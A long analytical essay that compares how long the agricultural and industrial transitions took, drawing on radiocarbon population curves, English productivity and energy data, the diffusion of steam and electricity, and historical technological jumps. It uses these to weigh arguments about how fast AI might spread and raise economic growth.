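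In 10 of 12 regions of western Europe, the curves rise significantly when farming arrives and then drop back towards the long-term trend. The central Balkans had a similar boom after about 6200 BCE and a bust by about 5400 BCE (Porčić, Blagojević and Stefanović 2016, *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans*). In Kyushu, in southern Japan, population growth shifted about 100 years after the first rice farming (*A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models*). Local growth rates could therefore respond within a few generations.

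Following earlier estimates, LaPolice and colleagues assume that land could support 20 times as many farmers as foragers. If farmers started at the forager density and grew at 3% a year, they would fill a region in about 100 years, and the rapid growth would then have to stop.

Over thousands of years, however, foraging and farming populations grew at about the same rate, according to *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, by Zahid, Robinson and Kelly. They used 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people were foragers, and found growth of 0.041% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, enough to double a population every 1,700 years. Growth was similar in European societies that were farming or taking it up. Zahid and colleagues conclude that climate or human biology set the growth rate, regardless of how people got their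 food.

That conclusion seems too strong. The fit leaves out the years between 6,000 and 3,000 years ago, when the Wyoming and Colorado curve levels off and then declines. A wider North American series shows no such decline. The foragers' fastest growth also came after the end of the ice age, when a warmer climate could have given them a one-time gain. And foragers probably could not have kept doubling until they reached the densities of farmers. Farming must have let populations keep growing past the point where foraging would have stopped them, even if the growth rate looked much the same for several thousand years.

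This matters for Hanson's claim that farming made growth about 250 times as fast, cutting the doubling time from 224,000 years to 909. Nobody has measured the 224,000-year figure. Tallavaara and Jørgensen note in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* (2020) that the prehistoric parts of world population curves are "usually assumed rather than inferred from data".

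The low figure is odd because present-day forager populations can grow much faster. In *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history*, Gurven and Davison (2019) report that ten small-scale societies, five of them hunter-gatherers, grew by an average of 1.6% a year. At just 1%, a group of 100 people would outnumber today's world population in less than 2,000 years, so foragers clearly didn't sustain such growth. Gurven and Davison calculate that in the fastest-growing groups, crashes alone could have kept long-run growth at zero only if severe ones came less than ten years apart. They think a mix of lower fertility or survival and occasional catastrophes is more realistic.

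Tax records from Sámi communities in northern Norway and Finland, who then lived mainly by hunting and gathering, show that their numbers rose by 1 to 3% a year for a while and then fell, sometimes because of war and sometimes because of hunger. One sharp fall, between 1645 and 1655, came just after a period of rapid growth. Tallavaara and Jørgensen then simulated populations that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years and produced artificial radiocarbon curves from them. The curves showed only the slow change in the average population, without the swings. A long-run growth rate from archaeology therefore tracks how many people the land could feed, and is a poor measure of how fast they multiplied when they had room.

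By the second standard, farming changed very little, because foragers and frontier farmers could both grow by about 1 to 3% a year. Hanson compares long-run totals, so these fast spurts don't refute his comparison. But the size of the jump in growth rate depends heavily on when the foragers' slow growth took place. If the population was half a million until 50,000 BCE and four million by 10,000 BCE, it doubled three times in 40,000 years, and the farming rate would be only about 15 times the rate just before it. The farming rate is about twice Zahid and colleagues' rate for foragers after the ice age.

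A 15-fold rise would still count as a past singularity, but a twofold rise would not. If the rise was only twofold, the big increase in growth would have come at the end of the ice age, and industry would be the only clear singularity left. *A model of long-term population growth* raises the related possibility that the growth from farming was one of several waves that followed new ways of getting food, some of them among foragers.

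### Comparing the dates with the growth models

The 2,400-year transition calculated from Hanson's fit runs from about 6060 to 3650 BCE. By the start of that period, non-shattering cereals already dominated much of southwest Asia, and farming was spreading through Europe. A world average weighted by size should lag behind the regions that farmed first.

That is only weak support for the model. Cereal domestication and the spread of farming across Europe also took a few millennia each, so almost any of these measures would seem to agree with it. If Zahid and colleagues are right, long-run growth did not change with farming, so there was no change whose length the model could estimate. The world growth rate may also have changed slowly because many quick local booms happened at different times. In that case, the few millennia are how long farmers took to reach enough places, and growth in any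 one place changed within a century or so.

### Collapses, and what people could notice

After the first booms, populations in many European regions fell by about 30 to 60%, a decline comparable to the Black Death. In central Europe the declines came 300 to 500 years after the first farmers settled, and people abandoned some regions almost completely, according to Complexity Science Hub's *POPULATION HAS NOT ONLY GROWN*. The causes are uncertain. The declines don't match seven records of past climate, so exhausted soil, disease or reliance on too few crops are possible causes, but some archaeologists still connect later declines in cereal growing with the weather. It is also unclear whether early farming tended to collapse everywhere. Most of the evidence had come from a few regions, so Roe and Hinz (2024) set out to test this worldwide in *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population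 declines through the global radiocarbon record*.

Allaby and colleagues think selection for domesticated traits in crops could also have slowed or reversed during fallow periods, leaving the plants partly domesticated for a time. So the change to farming could stall for centuries or be undone in one region while it continued worldwide.

People in the first farming regions could hardly have noticed that their crops were changing. With an advantage of 0.3% a year, the share of non-shattering plants rises by at most two percentage points in 25 years. The end of a boom would also have been hard to foresee. *The Invisible Cliff* models farmers moving into nearly empty land and finds that they live comfortably for a long time and then fall quickly into hardship, with few warning signs more than several generations ahead.

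Migrant farmers arrived with sheep, seed grain and large families, cleared the best land and mostly married each other. Their frontier moved only about 25 km in a generation, but a forager living within those 25 km could have seen farmers take over their valley within their lifetime.

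## The economic history of the Industrial Revolution

Historians of the Industrial Revolution can work from wages, prices and population counts instead of charred grain and skeletons. The English records go back to the thirteenth century. Yet estimates of how long the change took in England alone range from about 50 years to nearly 300, mostly because researchers have timed different things.

### How researchers reconstruct English output

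No office measured England's output before 1850, so economists estimate it from surviving records. Some estimate what each sector, such as farms, workshops and services, produced, partly from the number of workers in each occupation, and then add the sectors together using prices as weights. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues used this method in a 2015 book to estimate output back to 1270.

Others start from pay. If wages, rents and the return on capital all rise faster than prices, productivity must be rising.

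Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, use a version that needs little more than wages and population, which are among the best-measured series over so long a period. In its simplest form, the real wage W depends on productivity A, the number of workers L and the amount of land Z, which doesn't change:

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z/L)^α

α measures how strongly crowding lowers wages. The Black Death can be used to estimate it because the plague cut the population suddenly and for reasons unrelated to wages. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives an α of 0.70, which means that halving the workforce would raise wages by about 62%. Any change in wages that population can't explain then counts as a change in productivity.

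England had almost exactly the same wages and population in the 1630s as in 1300. If productivity had grown in between, the same number of people on the same land would have earned more. After the 1630s, population and wages began to rise together, which is possible under the equation only if productivity is growing.

The method uses the wages of building labourers and assumes that employers paid them what their work added to output. If employers had once held wages down and slowly lost the power to do so, the rise in pay would look like rising productivity. The number of days people worked is also in dispute. One recent series shows people working many more days after 1600 than before. Using it raises estimated productivity growth between 1600 and 1800 from 2% to 3% a decade but doesn't change when that growth starts.

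### A sudden break or a slow build-up

The older national accounts, by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, showed a sharp take-off, with income per person growing at about 1.6% a year between 1801 and 1831. In the 1980s, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley argued that British growth had been much slower, and Crafts put the figure for those years at about 0.5%. Much of the difference comes from the weight given to a few fast-growing industries. An industry growing at 10% a year adds one percentage point to national growth if it makes up a tenth of the economy, but only a tenth of a point if it makes up a hundredth. Cotton was growing very fast, but most people still worked in trades that had hardly changed.

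ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* gives a similarly low growth rate for output per worker, less than 0.4% a year from 1770 to 1830. According to Mokyr's *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, the lower estimates led some historians to argue that "Industrial Revolution" was a misleading name because it suggested a change as abrupt as the French Revolution.

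The revision also moved the start of growth earlier. If Britain reached its nineteenth-century income by growing slowly, it must already have been fairly rich in 1750, so it must have grown before then. Broadberry's reconstruction shows output per person growing by about 0.2% a year between 1270 and 1700, and by about 0.5% between 1700 and 1870. *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025) treats north-west Europe's growth after 1700 as the continuation of a process that began in the fourteenth century. The Yangzi Delta in China, by contrast, kept alternating between growth and decline and sank to a new low.

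The economic historian Gregory Clark argues in *The Industrial Revolution* that the change was much quicker. He finds that productivity growth in England rose from close to zero to close to 1% a year, seemingly within 50 years of 1800, which is "the blink of an eye" on the scale of human history.

Bouscasse and colleagues take a position between these views. They find no productivity growth before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. The 1600 date is uncertain, because their simplest model gives only a 60% chance that growth began before the English Civil War (around 1640) and a 73% chance that it began before the Glorious Revolution of 1688. However, their fuller models all favour 1600.

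For longer-run comparisons, *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* (Clancy, 2026) uses figures for output per person from 1252 to 1913.

| Estimate | What grew | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Deane and Cole | Income per person | 1.6% (1801–31) |
| Crafts | Income per person | 0.5% (1801–31) |
| ITIF | Output per worker | Under 0.4% (1770–1830) |
| Broadberry's 2015 book | Output per person | 0.2% (1270–1700), 0.5% (1700–1870) |
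| Clancy | Output per person | 0.07% (1252–1652), 1.02% (1850–1913) |
| Clark | Productivity | Near 0, rising to near 1% within 50 years of 1800 |
| Bouscasse and colleagues | Productivity | 0 (1250–1590), 0.2% (1600–1800), 0.5% (1810–60) |

Some of these figures conflict less than they appear to. After the Black Death, the survivors had about twice as much land each, so output per person rose without anyone finding a better way to farm. Broadberry can therefore find growth from the fourteenth century while Bouscasse and colleagues find no gain in productivity until 1600. The end date also matters. Output per person grew quickly in the second half of the seventeenth century, so an average that ends in 1652 is much lower than one that ends in 1700.

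Clark also measures productivity, so the disagreement with him is real. His long series, built from wages, rents and returns, implies that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. That is hard to believe, because Robert Allen, working from farm output, finds that agricultural productivity rose by 162% between 1500 and 1850. Clark himself remarked that the swings in his series were inexplicable unless they were errors. Bouscasse and colleagues traced part of the problem to a mistake in the 2010 version, which produced a false drop of about a fifth between the 1540s and 1550s. They estimate that productivity nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850. This evidence supports growth before 1700 more strongly than it supports a single break around 1800, although nearly every series grows faster after 1800.

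Britain's long-run growth improved in the second half of the eighteenth century because the economy shrank less in bad years. *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance* (Broadberry and Wallis, 2025) calculates average growth as the share of years in which the economy grew times the average gain in those years, minus the share in which it shrank times the average loss. Output per person rose in 52% of years between 1700 and 1750 and in 54% between 1750 and 1800, but the average gain in those years fell from 2.85% to 2.47%.

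They find the same pattern in 18 European and New World countries. Growth per person rose from 1.40% a year in 1820–70 to 2.55% in 1950–2008, and 79% of the rise came from economies shrinking less. Someone living through the British Industrial Revolution would therefore have seen fewer of the slumps that used to wipe out the gains, rather than a run of unusually good years.

### Coal in place of land

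The most developed explanation for the speed-up after 1800 is that the economy stopped depending so heavily on land. Before coal, nearly all energy came from plants, which needed land and served as food for people, feed for animals or wood for fires. More people on the same land meant less for each person. The shares are calculated from the historian E. A. Wrigley's estimates of energy use in England and Wales, which Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce.

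| Year | All energy (petajoules) | Coal (petajoules) | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1560 | 65 | 7 | 11% |
| 1700 | 169 | 84 | 50% |
| 1750 | 231 | 141 | 61% |
| 1800 | 517 | 409 | 79% |
| 1850 | 1,835 | 1,689 | 92% |

Wrigley notes in a VoxEU article that Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, among the best-informed people of their time, all ruled out prolonged growth. They had good reason to, because the supply of land was fixed. Wrigley (2003) says in a British Academy lecture that most people had always lived close enough to hunger to mean the prayer for daily bread literally.

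To measure the escape from this limit, Bouscasse and colleagues let α change after 1760. In the fuller model, which includes capital, α also gives the percentage by which output would rise if land increased by 1%. They infer it from rents, which rose only modestly even though the growth of population and capital should have made land very scarce and sent rents soaring. In the model, this implies that land had become less important, and α falls from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 by 1860.

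This affects how sudden the break looks. Productivity growth jumps from 3% a decade before 1800 to 16% afterwards if α is held constant, but rises only from 2% to 5% if α is allowed to fall. About two thirds of what looked like faster productivity growth in the nineteenth century then counts as a change in the inputs that production required. Bouscasse and colleagues accept that the distinction is partly bookkeeping, because a steam engine that saves land is also an invention. Counting such savings as productivity growth gives something like Clark's sharp break, while counting them separately gives a gentle acceleration.

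The fall in α also raised the level that wages could eventually reach. In a Malthusian economy, rising productivity and a growing population pull wages in opposite directions, and they balance at a wage that depends on how fast productivity grows and how much crowding hurts. In logarithms,

long-run wage = μ / (α × γ) + a constant

where μ is productivity growth per decade and γ measures how much population growth responds to income. In the version of the model that allows for changes in days worked, productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually raise wages about fourfold with land's pre-industrial weight, and 19-fold with its weight in 1860. Either would take centuries, because population responded slowly. Doubling people's incomes added only 3 to 6 percentage points to population growth per decade.

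Workers gained little from rising productivity until land became less of a constraint on the economy. Between 1730 and 1800, real wages in England fell slightly because the population was growing so fast. Historians call this kind of stagnation Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who blamed employers for keeping the gains. Bouscasse and colleagues think population pressure on land is enough to explain it.

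*Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay on the same research, argues that replacing land would have been enough to produce the observed growth with no other gain in productivity. This is a stronger claim than the research makes. Productivity growth still more than doubled after 1800 in the model with a falling α, so replacing land was only part of the change. The timing also fits the essay's claim poorly. Coal supplied half of all energy by 1700, and its use grew faster between 1560 and 1700 (about 1.8% a year) than between 1700 and 1750 (about 1.0%). Coal for heating was evidently not enough, and the large change came only when engines could turn its heat into motion.

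Rents can also stay flat for other reasons. If a country imports cotton and grain instead of producing more wool and wheat itself, its land becomes less important even without engines. Bouscasse and colleagues do not separate the effect of English coal from that of land abroad, so the fall in α reflects both.

Even so, the essay usefully contrasts farming, under which land still limited growth, with coal and machines, which loosened that limit. This would explain why the local booms of early farming ended within a few centuries, while industrial growth has so far continued.

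### How long the change took, in Britain and elsewhere

According to *The Modern Economy*, much of Western Europe, the United States and Canada was rich by 1900, while some other parts of the world took far longer. GlobeChart's *Long-Run GDP per Capita* describes a gap between rich and poor countries that widened from 1820 to 1950, after which Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and then China began to catch up.

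A fair comparison with Britain is how long each of these countries took to make the same gain. In Angus Maddison's estimates, British income per person rose about sixfold between 1840 and 1973. Japan made the same gain, from a similar starting level, between 1950 and 1973. South Korea took a little under three decades from 1960, and China about three decades from 1978.

| What is timed | Dates | Length |
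|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of British productivity, on Clark's estimate | Around 1800 | About 50 years |
| Growth rate of English productivity, from the first break to the second, in Bouscasse and colleagues | 1600–1810 | About 210 years |
| Growth rate of British output per person, in Clancy | 1652–1850 | About 200 years |
| Land's weight in English production falling by nearly half | 1760–1860 | 100 years |
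| Coal going from 10% to 90% of energy in England and Wales | 1550s to about 1840 | About 280 years |
| Sixfold rise in income per person, Britain | 1840–1973 | About 130 years |
| The same rise in Japan | 1950–73 | 23 years |
| The same rise in South Korea and China | From 1960 and from 1978 | Just under 30 years each |
| World growth rate, from the usual British starting date to its peak | 1760–1960s | About 200 years |

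Most estimates of how long the Industrial Revolution took in Britain fall between one and three centuries. Only Clark's is shorter, and it depends on a productivity series with known problems.

Japan's figure makes its transition look faster than it was. The country had been industrialising since the late nineteenth century, and in 1950 it was still poorer than before the war, so some of the growth was recovery. Japan's transition took about a century if counted from its first modern factories. The figures for South Korea and China are less distorted, though both countries had some industry before their fast growth began.

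The catch-up cases suggest that Britain spent much of its industrialization inventing things and finding out which of them worked. Countries that could buy the machines and copy the methods industrialized faster, but even with growth of 6 to 8% a year per person, they needed a generation to build the factories, train the workers and move them off the land.

The countries that caught up quickly are a selected group, picked out because they were fast. Most poor countries had access to much the same technology after 1950 and did not catch up. Broadberry and Wallis report that between 1950 and 2011, output per person grew by 0.85% a year in the poorest countries and 2.83% in the richest. When the poor countries grew, they grew faster than the rich ones, but they shrank in 37% of years, compared with 16% for the rich countries, and their slumps were deeper. A fast transition is therefore possible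 once a technology exists, but far from certain. The difference seems to depend largely on whether a country can avoid losing what it has gained, which Broadberry and Wallis attribute ultimately to institutions and political stability.

World economic growth peaked in the 1960s, at about 5.7% a year in De Long's series. Population growth supplied roughly 2 points of that and De Long's allowance for new goods another 0.7, which leaves about 3% a year per person. The peak came when the leading countries were growing quickly and several large followers were catching up. The start of the world's transition is harder to date, because Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* joins two databases at 1820, close to where the growth rate turns up. Counting to the 1960s peak, the transition took about 200 years if it began in 1760, and about 360 if it began with the English break of 1600.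 Hanson's simple sum of exponentials, fitted to the world figures alone, gave about 265 years.

### Clancy's case against a tenfold jump

People who expect AI to produce explosive growth often cite the Industrial Revolution as proof that growth rates can multiply. Clancy sets out their argument in the July 2026 essay and then objects to it. British output per person grew by 0.07% a year for four centuries and by 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913, a 15-fold increase in the growth rate. Proponents argue that if this could happen once, a jump from 2% to 20% should not seem absurd.

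Clancy first objects that a tenfold jump in the growth rate meant something very different in 1700. Ten times 0.07% is 0.7%, and the British had already seen plenty of years with growth that high. Today, ten times the usual rate would be far outside anyone's experience.

According to Broadberry and Wallis, British output per person rose in about half of all years in the first half of the eighteenth century. Growth in those years averaged 2.85%, about 40 times the old long-run average. In the richest countries since 1950, growth in years when output per person rose has averaged about 3.8%, less than twice the long-run rate.

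But this objection is almost true by definition, because when the average is close to zero, any good year is a huge multiple of it. The 15-fold figure has the same weakness. If the starting rate is the 0.2% that Broadberry found for 1270–1700, the same rise to 1.02% is only fivefold. Clancy shows that multiples of a tiny number are a poor guide, but does not yet show how large a comparable jump would be now.

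For that, Clancy uses a different unit, the standard deviation of growth from year to year, which measures how far a typical year falls from the average. He expresses the British acceleration in these units and applies the same number of units to a modern economy. The result is growth of about 2.8% a year in the leading countries. In symbols,

new rate = current rate + (old rise / old standard deviation) × current standard deviation

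The yearly figures from Broadberry and Wallis allow a rough check of Clancy's figure, assuming growth rates follow a bell curve. Britain's good years in 1700–50 then imply a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. The rise in growth from 0.07% to 1.02% is 0.95 points, or 0.27 standard deviations. For rich countries since 1950, the standard deviation comes out at 2.2 to 2.8 points, depending on the group of countries. Coefficient Giving puts growth per person in the leading countries at about 2% a year since 1900. Adding 0.27 standard deviations to that gives 2.6 to 2.8%, so Clancy's figure holds up with different inputs.

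It is more sensitive to where the Industrial Revolution ends. Clancy stops in 1913, close to Shalizi's 1918, but the leading countries afterwards grew about twice as fast as Britain had. Counting the whole rise from 0.07% to 2% gives a jump of 0.55 standard deviations. An equivalent jump today would raise growth to 3.2 to 3.5%, which is higher than Clancy's answer but still far below 20%.

A critic could also say that yearly variation is the wrong measure. Much of the variation before 1800 came from harvests, so it reflected the weather. A Londoner in 1700 had lived through years of 3% growth, but through nothing like 1850–1913, when output per person rose by about 90%. At the old rate, it would have risen by less than 5% over the same number of years. Measuring the variation in 50-year averages would answer this objection. If each year's growth were independent of the last, the result would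 not change, because the old and new standard deviations would shrink in the same proportion. If the old swings tended to cancel out, the equivalent jump today would be larger. For example, if 50-year averages varied by 0.2 points then and by 0.3 points now, the jump would take growth to about 3.4%.

The better reply is that no measure of variation inside the old economy could have predicted the size of the change. On the land account, growth before 1800 was slow because land was scarce, and how far it could rise depended on what coal and machines made possible, not on how unreliable the harvest was. Clancy's calculation shows how large the Industrial Revolution was by the standards of its own time, but it can't show how large a change would be if some other limit were removed. Arguing about that requires asking what limits growth now and whether anything could replace it.

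Broadberry and Wallis's findings also support Clancy's view. Most of the past improvement in growth came from having fewer and milder years when the economy shrank, and rich countries have few such years left to remove. If every shrinking year since 1950 had been an average good year instead, rich countries' growth would have been only about 0.6 to 1 percentage point higher. Growing much faster than that would require good years well beyond what the leading countries have managed, and only countries that were catching up have had such years.

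Economists who start from theory instead of precedent estimate somewhat higher growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, find nothing in standard growth theory that limits growth to single digits, but consider 4 to 5% a year a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Compounding widens the gap between that baseline and Clancy's figure. After 15 years, an economy growing at 2% is 35% larger, one growing at 2.8% is about 50% larger, and one growing at 4.5% has almost doubled.

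Clancy's figure can't be set directly against Hanson's 60-fold jump, because Clancy measures output per person and Hanson measures total output.

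## How quickly single technologies spread

Hanson doesn't count writing, printing, the steam engine, electricity or the computer among his singularities, though others have called them revolutions and sometimes singularities. In IEEE Spectrum, he wrote that whatever caused farming and industry was far more potent than fire, writing, computers or plastics, because most innovations happen within a growth era and don't change its growth rate. He didn't name printing, steam or electricity, but the same reasoning excludes them.

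His reason is that each part of a rich economy, such as farming, mining, energy, communications, transport or construction, makes up only a small percentage of the total, so even a spectacular improvement in one of them changes the total very little. For example, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it, so its growth rate rose from about 0.7% to 1.6% a year. Even if books had made up 1% of the economy, this would have added only about 0.01 percentage points to the economy's annual growth.

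Computers are a harder case because they spread to nearly every industry. The economists Oliner and Sichel estimated that computing and telecoms supplied half of the growth in US labour productivity between 1974 and 1990, and almost three quarters of it between 1996 and 2001. Yet Hanson saw roughly steady growth in world output from 1950 to 2003, with no visible effect from any particular invention. A technology can supply most of an economy's growth without raising the long-run rate if older sources of growth run out at the same time.

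Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* gives writing and printing a larger role, as changes in information that prepared the way for farming and industry. The order is right for industry, since printing began about 150 years before English productivity started to grow. It is right for farming only if cave pictures and tally marks count as writing, because the first written records appeared thousands of years after the first crops.

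### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) estimated how much steam added to British labour productivity growth in successive periods after that. His estimates combine the gain from giving workers more engines and railways with the saving from cheaper steam power. Between 1870 and 1910, for instance, the annual cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in 1900 prices. With 9.66 million horsepower in use, the saving came to 1.84% of national output, or about 0.05% a year over the 40 years.

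| Period | Steam engines (% a year) | Railways (% a year) | Total (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none yet | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | none yet | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam added almost nothing to British economic growth for 60 years after Watt's patent. Crafts first put the lag between the patent and steam's main effect at about 80 years, but the published version (Crafts 2004) put the peak about a hundred years after the patent. That peak came about 150 years after Thomas Newcomen's mine pump of 1712.

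Steam power spread slowly mainly because the engines weren't good enough. Newcomen's engine burned about 30 pounds of coal for work that took Watt's 12.5 pounds, a mid-nineteenth-century engine 5, and an early twentieth-century one 2. High-pressure engines saved the most coal, but they needed stronger boilers, and in textile mills they didn't pay until the 1840s. A horsepower in a Lancashire mill cost the same in 1830 as in 1800, and water wheels still supplied as much power as steam.

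Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024), by the technology writer Jason Crawford, adds mechanical reasons for the slow spread of steam power. Early engines could only push back and forth, so the best way to run a factory with one was to pump water upstream to turn a water wheel. Steam engines also never became light enough for most farm work. The number of horses in the United States rose as railways spread, because horses still had to carry goods from the station.

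Crafts's figures also limit how much of the Industrial Revolution the steam engine can explain. Land was already becoming less important in English production after 1760, and productivity growth picked up around 1810, when steam was adding about 0.02% a year. This method would miss any benefits that steam had in other industries, but those were probably small before 1850, because the big advances in textile machinery came from inventors working with other kinds of power.

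### Electric motors

American factories first used electric motors in the mid-1880s. By 1900, motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving machinery, and only 3% of homes had electric light, according to figures from the economist Paul David's 1990 article in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Devine (1983) found that steam engines provided around 80% of the power at the turn of the century and electric motors about 78% by 1929. On an S-shaped curve through those figures, the motors' share took about 30 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

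Productivity in American manufacturing began to surge nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened. David and Wright (1999) found in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. The surge reached 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

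The delay came mostly from the old factories, which still worked. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners at first just added electric motors to turn sections of the shafts. The large gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Managers could then remove the shafts, use a light single-storey building, and arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could also alter one department without stopping the rest of the plant. But these changes required a new factory, and few owners would scrap one that still worked.

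Conditions outside the factory mattered too. Electricity became much cheaper in real terms from about 1914 to 1917, as regional power companies replaced small local plants. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the early 1920s real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had good reason to save labour. Investment was also booming. If these changes had come in 1905 or 1935, the lag might have been quite different, so 40 years is a poor guide to how long other technologies take to spread.

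Even this surge had a limited effect on the whole economy. Over the decade, productivity rose 76% in manufacturing but only about 22%, or 2% a year, across the private economy.

### From one country to another

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over the last two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies arrived faster. An earlier draft (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) gave a fairly similar average of 47 years, and *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, from the World Intellectual Property Organization, gave 41 years for 31 technologies and 139 countries.

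These lags measure when a technology arrives, but a country can have a technology for decades and hardly use it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, separates arrival from the extent of use for 25 technologies by comparing the curves of use over time in different countries. A curve with the same shape but a later start means the technology arrived later, and one that stays lower means people use it less.

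Since the late eighteenth century, the gap between when technologies arrive in rich and poor countries has narrowed greatly, but the gap in how heavily those countries use them has widened. Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018) gives Comin and Mestieri's average arrival lag as 130 years for spindles, which they date to 1779, and 110 years for ships, which they date to 1788. Comin and Mestieri attribute much of the nineteenth-century divergence in incomes to late arrival, and the twentieth-century divergence to low use.

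Countries that lag in using a technology eventually catch up. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the gap between countries in their use of a typical technology shrinks by about 4% a year, which halves it in about 17 years. Convergence has been three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for earlier ones.

### Sudden jumps

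A technology can spread slowly and still improve suddenly. Researchers at AI Impacts looked for sudden improvements by extending the past trend in some measure and calculating how many years early a new result arrived. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump large if it was 100 years or more, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new result to fall well outside it.

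They checked 38 trends and found ten events that caused large, robust jumps.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
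| The Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge spans | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
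| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

About a third of the trends had at least one such jump. That overstates how common the jumps are, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counts 12 big jumps in 50 technologies. A guess in the discussion there is that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would make the share 8%.

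The jumps were usually in measures other than usefulness. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the steamship *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have gone faster by ship. The cable failed after about a month. Nuclear weapons weren't clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same energy. The study found no robust jump from the printing press, penicillin or Eli Whitney's cotton gin. Progress on two AI measures, chess ratings and early image recognition, was also fairly smooth.

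Steady progress can produce a jump if a technology has to pass some threshold before anyone can use it. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until one had a range of about 1,600 miles. The first plane to make the crossing, in 1919, was already four times as fast as the best liners. AI might spread in a similar way if employers won't hand over a job until AI reaches a certain level of reliability.

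Jumps also tend to come with a lasting change of pace. Grace counted 15 trends in which progress sharply changed speed, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, adds that the first version of a technology almost always has little practical value but that improvement is then very quick. Newcomen's engine fits only the first part of this pattern, since Watt's patent came 57 years later.

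### The case that AI will take decades

Crawford expects AI to follow the pattern of steam and electricity. He thinks it could begin a new era of double-digit growth, but he guesses that it will take decades to spread, based on how long farming and industry took.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that AI methods can improve very fast, but companies still have to turn them into products, and people and organisations have to change how they work. AlphaZero mastered a game in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to prove each version safe before letting it learn from harder roads. A tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.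 Much of organisations' knowledge is also unwritten, so an AI system can't read it.

Their argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from later in 2025, they say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how much anyone agrees with them.

In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) writes that the world is in the first five years of a 50-year diffusion of AI. Lambert had just spent a few weeks away from work for a wedding and had used AI only for searches and creative jobs such as a seating chart. Lambert argues that earlier industrial revolutions gave people cheap clothes, plumbing and better light, while AI has so far given most people very few new things they can touch.

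However, changes in output can take a long time to show up in everyday life. Lambert also cites Engels' pause, when British output grew for decades but working-class wages didn't. He expects much faster change in office work, which he puts at roughly half the US economy and where AI already is, or soon will be, as basic as electricity. So the 50 years apply to society as a whole, and some kinds of work could change in far less time.

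### Why AI might spread faster

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is logically fair, but it gives no reason to expect AI to spread faster than they did. The causes of the earlier delays are more useful for judging how fast AI will spread.

A factory owner switching to electric motors in 1900 had to get a power supply, buy the motors and write off a working plant, whereas an office that wants an AI system already has the computers and internet connection. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant delivery removes one source of delay, but think it has made AI spread only slightly faster, since workers still have to learn new habits.

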